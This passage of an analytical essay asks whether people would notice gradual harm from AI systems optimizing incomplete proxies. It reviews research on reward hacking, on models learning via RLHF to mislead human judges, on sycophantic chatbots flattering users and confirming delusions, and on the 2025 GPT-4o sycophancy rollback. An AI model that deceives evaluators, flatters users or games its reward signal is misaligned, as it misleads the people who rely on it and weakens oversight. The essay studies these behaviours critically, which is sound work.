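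People can also pool what they know. If 560 people with entirely separate circles of acquaintances compared notes for a year before and a year after the change, they would have the 84,000 person-years they needed in each period. But they would have to agree on what to count and trust each other's numbers, and the result would be a statistic. A national death register does the same job far better. In the country of 10 million, the extra deaths would stand out by about 22 standard errors in a single year. Deaths are harder to hide than burglaries, so an objector could reasonably trust such a register for longer than most official figures, but she would still be relying on good measurement.

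### Complaints in good years

Suppose that 70 percent of people say things are getting worse in years when they aren't, and 80 percent say so in years when they are. An official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this is a bad year. She asks one person, who complains. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a bad year is now

(0.8 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.22.

The complaint raises the observer's probability of a decline from 20 percent to about 22 percent. If the person had said things were fine, that probability would have fallen to 14 percent. When most people complain every year, a contented answer is stronger evidence than a complaint.

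Nostalgia is one reason people might complain in good years. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of news passages that trigger cognitive biases, describes declinism as judging the present against a selectively reconstructed, rosier past. Nostalgia sets the baseline too high and a moving baseline sets it too low, but the two errors don't usefully cancel. Suppose a person remembers every past level as 15 percent better than it was. With no decline, she feels a shortfall of 13 percent. With a decline of 1 percent a year and a five-year baseline, the shortfall she feels eventually reaches about 17 percent. If she complains at 10 percent, she would complain in both cases, so her complaints wouldn't show whether her life was getting worse.

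The official can still tell good years from bad ones with a large survey, even though each answer gives her almost no information. If she surveys 1,000 people chosen at random, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points in a good year. The difference between 70 and 80 percent is then about seven standard errors, so she could be nearly certain which kind of year it was.

This works only if the good-year rate is stable. Suppose a scandal, an election or a run of gloomy news can shift the rate, so that it is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 10 points in good and bad years alike. A survey of the entire population that finds 80 percent complaining then raises the official's estimate only from 20 to 29 percent. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the same result raises it to 65 percent. Asking more people doesn't help in either case, because the remaining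 uncertainty is about how much complaining is normal this year.

Encouraging people to speak up more readily may not help either. When Hong's detectors monitored a simulated two-legged walking robot, they gave false alarms in 12 to 44 percent of runs with almost no drift. At a somewhat higher drift rate, settings that caught more real drift gave roughly proportionally more false alarms, and none did meaningfully better than chance. For two of the other robots, most settings separated drift from noise well. The benefit of speaking up more readily therefore depends on whether people complain for reasons connected to the decline.

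### A person who keeps updating the proxy

A more encouraging model supports the objection. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each, but can change the world only through a robot. She can't list everything she cares about, so the robot's proxy covers only *J* attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*. The robot keeps increasing the proxy toward the highest value it can reach. Resources are limited, so past some point it can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

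The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers put revenue and engagement in the proxy. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they leave it out, along with diversity.

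Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, none of them can fall below zero, and the system treats the two attributes in each pair equally.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout the table. True utility also rises at first, so early users who praise the changes are right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI training, where high proxy scores accompany real quality early on but later come from superficial features.

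Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds beyond the example. By their first theorem, if a robot settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy must end at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute a little more to raise the proxy further.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which true utility falls without limit. For every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states at least as good as *u* must be compact. Loosely, states far enough away in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must also be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, every incomplete proxy that rewards increases in its attributes eventually drives utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is.

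The proof starts from a feasible state with the highest proxy score among those with utility at least *u*. The robot can still raise the score by reducing an attribute the proxy omits, provided that attribute isn't already at its minimum. No feasible state with utility at least *u* has a score that high, so if the robot keeps optimizing the proxy, utility must fall below *u*. Conversely, if the sets aren't compact, some incomplete proxy doesn't force utility down in this way.

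Diminishing returns are enough to make the sets compact, given some technical conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it,

(∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*)/(∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*),

where *U* is utility, *C* measures the use of resources and *sᵢ* is the level of the attribute. The condition holds if sensitivities never rise and tend toward zero as attributes increase, utility and resource use both add up separately across attributes, and the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive amount.

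Next they let the person intervene at regular intervals. Each time, she sees everything that has happened and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. If the robot might waste resources, her safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, so it reduces the missing attributes only as much as it must to increase the proxy.

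With an efficient robot, she can choose the *J* attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities. Any small change that raises the proxy then moves resources from where they matter less to where they matter more, so true utility rises too. This is guaranteed only near the current state, because sensitivities change as the robot works. If she keeps updating the proxy before the robot leaves that neighborhood, utility keeps rising until the top *J* + 1 attributes are equally sensitive.

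In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement start with sensitivities of 0.5 each, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, all the sensitivities are 0.1 and the designers should stop. If they had gone too far, they could have put diversity and well-being in the proxy and brought them back.

This is the best formal support for the detection objection. The person can't write down everything she cares about, but she can tell when she is losing some of it, much as someone can feel lonely without being able to define a measure of friendship. She doesn't need a complete proxy as long as she looks often enough and corrects what has gone wrong.

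The proof assumes, however, that she sees the true level of every attribute, including those she couldn't put in the proxy, and knows how much each one matters at the margin and what resources it requires. Her baseline doesn't move, she sees rare harms as clearly as common ones, and she never raises a false alarm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work.

Suppose instead that the designers believe false reports that diversity and well-being are still at 7. When revenue and engagement reach 6, the true levels of the other two have fallen to about 3.7, and the designers should change the proxy. But on the reported figures, revenue and engagement still have the higher sensitivities, so the designers keep them as the proxy. They see no reason to switch until revenue and engagement pass 7, when diversity and well-being have fallen to 1 and true utility is back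 where it started. Checking every day instead of every year wouldn't help, since the false reports would still lead the designers to keep the wrong proxy.

The designers can catch the error only by checking the reports against the resource limit. If all four attributes really stood at 7, their squares would add up to 196, and the system has resources for only 100, so the reports must be false. But this check requires knowing what the whole system can produce, which is much harder than noticing how one's own life is going.

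In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems that learn from people's choices between courses of action when people see only part of what happened. Such a system learns to do what looks best to them. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, when this differs from what is best, the system will make people overestimate its performance, work on impressing them to the detriment of the task, or both. In some cases designers could correct for this if they knew exactly what people believed about the parts hidden from them, but in others even that wouldn't reveal what people wanted.

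Experiments with repeated updating partly support the objection, but they also assume accurate judges. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model against a proxy for human preferences, collected new judgments of its answers, retrained the proxy and repeated the process for four rounds. The gap between proxy and true scores generally shrank, although the gains leveled off after about three rounds and a small gap remained. A larger model stood in for the human judges and also defined the true score, so the judgments came directly from the standard the proxy was supposed to match.

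Restarting each round from the original language model worked most reliably. When Wolf and colleagues instead kept training the model from the previous round, it failed to recover after the second round of overoptimization, even though they kept updating the proxy. People correcting an economy would be in the harder position, since they can't return its institutions to an earlier state.

People also can't count on being able to turn the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the robot must not hinder the person's ability to change its proxy, but in the scenario Christiano described on AXRP, people eventually lose that ability.

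The guarantee also requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. Slower change is always safer for someone who sees every attribute perfectly. But a person with a five-year baseline who notices a shortfall only when it reaches 10 percent would notice a decline of 3 percent a year and miss one of 1 percent a year, so if the robot slowed the decline to 1 percent, she would never ask for the proxy to change.

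## Experiments on whether people can judge their own outcomes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee holds for a person who sees every outcome accurately. Researchers have tested how accurately real people judge their working speed, their quarrels, their loneliness and pictures that change in front of them.

### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for about five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and early-2025 versions of Anthropic's Claude.

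Before the coin flips, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24 percent. After the study, they thought it had reduced it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the average developer would therefore have spent 119 minutes with AI and believed it took about 80. Doing the work had corrected only about a tenth of their error. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with economists predicting a reduction of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

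The developers' predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could usually tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged AI's effect on those times, believing it had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The trial therefore mainly tests the objection's third premise, that people can find the source of a change. The developers never did the same task with and without AI, so they had to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Anyone who asks whether AI has made their own life better or worse has to make a similar guess.

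Each developer had only about 15 tasks, too few to settle the question alone. Even with all 246 tasks, the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, and with a sixteenth of the data it would be roughly four times as wide. This noise would explain why individual guesses varied, but not why the developers guessed, on average, that they had sped up.

Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from times that the developers themselves reported for each task. This gives the objector some support, because the developers supplied the evidence that contradicted their own impression. They lacked random assignment and someone to add up the times.

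It's also unclear whether the developers were worse off. Some said working with AI took less effort. When developers used it, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it reviewing output, prompting, waiting or idle. Becker and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier. If they were, a developer who said the tool helped was wrong about her speed but may have been right that it left her better off.

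### What still stands in 2026

The slowdown depended on the setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time they spent on it by about 21 percent, with a wide confidence interval.

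AI tools have also improved since early 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
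| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one participant finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made people choosier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

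METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, so the first trial is not good evidence that current tools slow programmers down. Its finding about belief is harder to replace, because METR knows of no other study that has compared what people thought AI did for their productivity with a field measurement of the same people. That finding comes from 16 developers. The later estimate for returning developers, an 18 percent time saving, is close to what the original group had believed about the earlier tools. A developer who believed throughout 2025 that AI saved 20 percent of their time may have been wrong in spring and about right by the end of the year, without getting any better at judging.

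Self-reported gains from AI have kept rising. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Reported gains in the value of the work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for quick tasks that they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

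A threefold speedup would mean 67 percent less time per task, far more than either estimate from the second trial. The gap doesn't prove an error, because the figures come from different people and the trial lost many of the tasks where AI helped most. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed answered the survey. But the trial's recruitment problems point to a difficulty for the detection objection. People can judge what a technology does to them by trying life without it, but as they come to depend on it, fewer will agree to try, whether or not it is helping them.

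### Approving wrong answers

The developers misjudged the tool even though nobody had trained it to make them feel fast. In the whimper story, systems learn to do whatever makes people rate them highly. An older experiment shows how this can happen without anyone intending it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people are likely to prefer. The researchers gave people a short time, such as 3 to 10 minutes, to judge whether a model's answers were correct, then checked their judgments against an answer key. After the training, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for questions about long texts and by 18.3 percent for programming problems.

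The models are now old, and the test was difficult for the judges. They weren't living with the consequences of the answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about direct experience. Someone who depended on one of the faulty programs for a month might well discover the fault. The experiment does cast doubt on repairs that rely on people's quick approval, because the training that raised approval also made it less informative.

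### Advice that flatters people

More recent experiments concern people's own quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported two experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. The journal version, published under the same title in 2026, added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 participants.

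They first measured how common the behavior was in 11 leading models. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them on average.

In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes. Some read a reply that endorsed what they had done, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds of live chat with either a flattering or a critical model. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they were and how willing they were to make amends. The table gives the average rating after flattery minus the average after criticism.

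| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with advice labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real disputes. A defender of the detection objection would expect this, because people who were there remember things that a chatbot can't persuade them to dismiss. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so memory may not be the reason. An effect of one point on a seven-point scale is still large for a single conversation.

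The participants didn't notice anything wrong with the advice. They rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. They often described flattering models as objective, fair or honest. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but flattery affected both groups' judgment of the dispute about equally.

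This is a problem for the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model who keeps updating the proxy. If the system learns from her ratings, and she gives higher ratings to advice that makes her less likely to repair a friendship, each update will make the advice worse. She knows about her quarrel directly, but her view of who caused it now depends partly on an adviser, so the objection's first premise is weaker for relationships than it seems. The fourth premise is also weaker, because people who feel they are in the right see less to fix.

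The design leaves some doubt about how much of the effect is due to flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic than they otherwise would have been. In the live chats, nobody heard the other person's side, so it is unknown which participants were at fault. Most of the outcomes were stated intentions. The closest thing to behavior was a letter to the other person, in which 75 percent of participants apologized or admitted fault after criticism and 50 percent did after flattery.

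### Four weeks with a chatbot

The detection objection looks strongest for loneliness, because people feel it directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

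The assigned conditions made little difference to loneliness. After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, the voice groups ended 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than the text group on a scale from 1 to 4, and people assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything. More worryingly, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more, even after adjustment for their answers at the start.

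But participants chose how much to talk to the chatbot. A bad month could make someone lonelier and more inclined to chat, and adjusting for how they felt on the first day wouldn't remove that effect. Most people also used the chatbot very little; the average was 5.3 minutes a day.

Over the four weeks, participants on average reported slightly less loneliness but also slightly less contact with other people. If the chatbot caused both changes, people felt better while their relationships weakened, and someone who relied on how lonely she felt would not have noticed that her relationships were weakening. Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot caused the changes, because every group used one. They note that holidays or the season could explain both.

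*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a one-week experiment that did include a control group. People felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than the controls. Loneliness also fell among the controls, so part of the fall that Fang and colleagues observed may not have been caused by chatbots.

These findings can both be true. A conversation with a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening even if making a habit of it leaves someone with fewer friends a year later. They would feel the relief right after each chat, while the loss would be slow and have many other possible causes. Although people can hardly be mistaken about feeling lonely, they can easily misjudge the cause. Nobody has yet shown that chatbots cause this slower loss, so for now loneliness offers a possible mechanism for the whimper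 story but little evidence for it.

### Changes that happen too gradually

The second premise requires people to recognize a change as it happens. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) tested this with photographs. Over 12 seconds, one object slowly appeared or vanished, or one region changed color. Participants knew something was changing and were trying to find it.

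| How the change happened | Objects found | Color changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% | 92% |
| Before and after a brief blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Gradually over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| No change shown, participants guessed | 16% | 20% |

People easily saw the changes when they happened all at once. When the colors changed gradually, people found fewer than a third of the changes, and they probably saw even fewer, because they could have found a fifth by guessing. Larger changes weren't reliably easier to find. Each group had only 9 to 13 people, so the percentages are rough, but the drop in detection from instant to gradual changes is too large to be due to chance.

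People were also better at finding color changes when a blank screen hid the moment of change than when they watched the change happen. Simons and colleagues suggest that those who expected an interruption tried to remember the first picture, while the others trusted that any visible change would catch their attention. One person in a pilot study decided on her own to study the picture at the start, shut her eyes until the end, and then compare.

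Her method helps the objector's case because it needs no measuring instrument. Someone who returns to their home town after ten years abroad can use it too, and may immediately see changes their neighbors have missed. But it works only if people know when to start remembering and what to remember. Also, a change in a photograph doesn't hurt the viewer, so failing to see a chimney fade tells us little about whether people would notice that they can no longer afford to heat the house.

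Records can also make a slow trend look sudden. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed people about 80 years of winter records from a fictional town. Some people saw a graph of average temperatures, while others saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that their trends were equally strong.

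The 766 people in the analysis rated the impact of climate change on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who saw the lake records gave it 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The result held with records from five real lakes (7.8 against 6.7) and when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures.

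A second experiment suggests why. Asked whether the data contained a point of pronounced change, 73 percent of people said yes for the lake and 56 percent for the temperatures. There was no such point in either, because the trend was gradual throughout. Liu and colleagues then built a statistical model of an ideal observer who looks for a single break in a series *X*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the break comes at year *i* is

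*P*(break at *i* | *X*) ∝ *P*(*X* | break at *i*) × *P*(break at *i*).

The model starts by giving every year the same probability of being the point of change, then calculates how well the data fit one constant level before year *i* and another after it. Temperatures vary a lot from winter to winter, so a slow rise can fit within the usual spread. Yes-or-no records have no separate measure of spread that could account for the trend, so the model more often detects a jump in the rate of freezing. When the researchers set the model to assume much less variation in temperature, it became more sensitive to breaks in the temperature data too.

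So people are more likely to take a slow decline seriously when it crosses a line they care about, such as a clinic closing or a bus no longer running. But the people who were shown the lake records also perceived a jump that wasn't there. Every graph contained some warming, so the experiment can't show whether yes-or-no records would also cause false alarms. A yes-or-no test is also easy for a system to satisfy. If the public judges a health service by whether the clinic is open, for example, a system can keep it open with only one nurse.

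### What short trials can't show

The experiments were brief, and little depended on getting the answer right.

| Experiment | Time per participant | What a wrong judgment could cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | About 31 hours of work | Some working time |
| Fang and colleagues | About 2.5 hours over 28 days | Possibly some contact with friends |
| Cheng and colleagues | One reply or conversation | An apology not made |
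| Wen and colleagues | A few minutes per answer | Nothing in their own lives |
| Liu and colleagues | About 2 minutes | Nothing in their own lives |
| Simons and colleagues | 12 seconds per picture | Nothing in their own lives |

The whimper story unfolds over years, but according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), earlier experiments on extended chatbot use lasted three to five weeks. If people's baseline took five years to adjust to a decline, it would move only about 1.5 percent of the way in four weeks, so these trials can't test whether people adjust. They also can't show whether people eventually notice that they have misjudged their outcomes. A developer who wrongly thinks she is 20 percent faster may start to wonder if she finishes no more projects that year than the year before.

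Experimenters cannot make people seriously ill or poor to find out whether they notice. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. These results give little reason to doubt that people notice hunger or assault, but more reason to doubt that they can tell how a useful, pleasant tool is affecting them.

The experimenters also questioned each person separately, while the objector imagines people comparing notes. Whether that helps depends on what they share. If 16,000 developers had shared impressions that were each too favorable by about 39 points, their average would have been just as wrong. Sharing times for tasks assigned at random would have exposed the mistake. People in a quarrel would learn most from comparing notes with the other party, but the flattering replies that Cheng and colleagues studied were less likely to mention that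 person or consider their point of view.

The 2026 survey provides slight evidence that people adjust their judgment once they hear about a measured error. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group. METR leans toward the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates toward the truth, but it can't rule out that they overcorrected or do work where AI helps less.

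## Records of AI systems in use

Records of deployed AI systems cover far more people than a trial can, and those people are making real decisions. The records can also show who first discovered that a system was serving people badly. In the case that best supports the objection that people would notice, ordinary users complained within days about a fault that the company's measurements had missed.

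### An update that users rejected

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model much more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's automated tests and A/B tests of the update had generally looked good. In the A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The programmer Simon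 Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the testers' impressions.

The ratings were also a poor check on this update. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used users' ratings to help decide whether the model was good enough to release. It thinks the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Training on users' approval probably made that approval less informative, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

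OpenAI's release reached everyone on Friday. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded from their feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days.

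This is what the objection predicts, except that users noticed the flattery by reading it, much as Dantzig noticed the vinegar by reading the menu, and not by seeing their lives get worse. Five days is too short for most people to discover that a chatbot's advice has damaged their marriage or their savings.

The number of users probably also helped people notice the flattery. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a figure of 500 million ChatGPT users a week. If one user in 100,000 disliked the flattery enough to complain in public, a test on 20,000 people would most likely produce no complaints, while the full release would produce about 5,000. A few thousand people complaining in the same week can also find each other and learn that they aren't imagining the change.

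A milder update might well have stayed in place. OpenAI had expected this one to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it. If it had been subtle, the tests would still have looked good, and testers and users would have had less to object to. Users could compare the April version with the one they had used the week before. If OpenAI had spread the same increase in flattery over twenty monthly updates, they would never have had a sudden change to react to. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no earlier version to compare with, and they rated flattering replies more highly than critical ones.

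OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the metrics are good. A test like this can catch slow drift if its questions stay the same, because the baseline is then fixed. But OpenAI made it a condition of release only after a sudden failure. A slow decline in a quality that nobody had thought to test would involve no sudden failure to prompt a new test. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should be a better target than a quick thumbs-up, although reported satisfaction is one of the proxies on Christiano's list.

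The objection's fourth premise, that people can act in time, was unusually easy to satisfy here because OpenAI alone controlled the model, still had the old version, and could easily restore it. Finding the cause was harder. OpenAI's early view was that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, although each had looked beneficial alone.

### What people did after talking to Claude

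In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for harm that users might not recognize. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from December 12 to 19, 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. In a check against human raters, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one step of theirs.

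The study counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion:

- **Belief.** In severe cases, Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information.
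- **Value judgment.** In severe cases, the user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude.
- **Action.** In severe cases, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

Severe potential for distorted belief was the most common kind, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had potential for at least one of the three kinds, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. According to the detection objection, relationships are where people should know their own situation best.

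Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They also examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of more than 500,000 conversations in a separate sample.

| Kind of distortion | Share of the 1.5 million conversations with signs of actual harm | Thumbs-up rate in rated conversations with such signs |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.048% | Above average |
| Value judgment | None found | Well below average |
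| Action | 0.018% | Well below average |

For all three kinds, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with only the potential for harm. They were rating the whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated different answers. Still, if they had noticed the potential for harm and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower.

Most of the people who showed regret had messaged a partner, a relative or someone they had dated, after Claude drafted the message or coached them on it. Some later told Claude that the message hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Often the recipient had rejected or blocked them, or a quarrel had got worse. They got a quick response from another person, and they knew which message had caused it.

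People who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them. In one group of about 50 cases, users were convinced of things like coordinated surveillance or vast fraud conspiracies. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and the consequences included lost money, legal trouble, isolation and poor health. These people could presumably feel their losses, but they attributed them to the wrong cause. Someone who thinks that intelligence agencies are persecuting her, for example, can blame the agencies for what goes wrong. This is the clearest example in these records of people experiencing harm directly without recognizing its cause.

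But Claude may not have been the original cause. It more often validated beliefs that users already held than invented new ones, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many people would have believed the same things anyway. The details also come from AI-written summaries, which Sharma and colleagues found weren't always faithful to the conversations.

The contrast between regretted actions and lasting beliefs comes partly from the method. The researchers often recognized that an action had gone against someone's values because the person expressed regret. Someone who sent the same kind of message and never regretted it would probably not have counted. Neither would someone who regretted it a month later and told a friend, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately. If only one in ten people who regretted an action said so in the same conversation, the true rate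 would be 0.18 percent instead of 0.018 percent. The records therefore can't show what fraction of harmed people notice.

Users' rated conversations with Claude do show something like the slow change that ChatGPT's users did not experience. From late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm increased, most sharply around June, though it stayed below 10 percent. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. New versions of Claude may have contributed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The ratings would have been a poor warning of the trend, because users tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more highly. The researchers found the trend by applying the same criteria to old and new records.

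### A decline that patients couldn't feel

ChatGPT's users could read the flattery themselves, but a colonoscopy patient relies on a doctor to examine her bowel with a camera and find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. If the doctor misses one, she feels no different afterward. If she develops cancer years later, she can't easily tell whether the growth was already there during the examination.

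In late 2021, four centers in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

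| Examinations | Patients | Share with an adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, system on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors detected growths without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the two groups of patients were equally likely to have growths, doctors found none in about 39 of the later patients in whom they would previously have found at least one.

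The doctors would have had trouble noticing this as well. The 19 of them averaged about 34 unaided examinations each in the later period. The average doctor would have found growths in 9.7 of those patients at the old rate and 7.6 at the new one. That difference is smaller than the typical chance variation in such a count, which is about 2.6. The decline became visible only when researchers went through the records of all four centers in 2022, and they published it in 2025.

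The last two rows of the table could have misled anyone who looked only at the later records. Doctors found growths in more patients with the system on than with it off, so AI seems to help, although a gap this small could easily be due to chance. But they found growths in fewer patients than in the earlier period, whether the system was on or off, although the drop with it on could also be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

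The evidence that AI caused the decline is weaker than the evidence that detection fell. All four centers adopted the system at about the same time, so the study can't separate the system's effect from anything else that changed that winter. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations almost doubled. Busier doctors might have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of their searching.

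The patients also differed. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower detection, and included more men, which should raise it. After adjustment for sex and for whether patients were at least 60, the odds of finding a growth were about 31 percent lower in the later group. Zhou thinks other differences between the groups probably remain. She also notes that there were few doctors and that the detection rate was well below the 35 percent target in the United States, which makes the result harder to apply there.

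Chance may account for part of the drop. Detection fell most at the two centers that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if chance had inflated those rates. The most dangerous findings also showed no sign of a decline. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was the same in both periods, and doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

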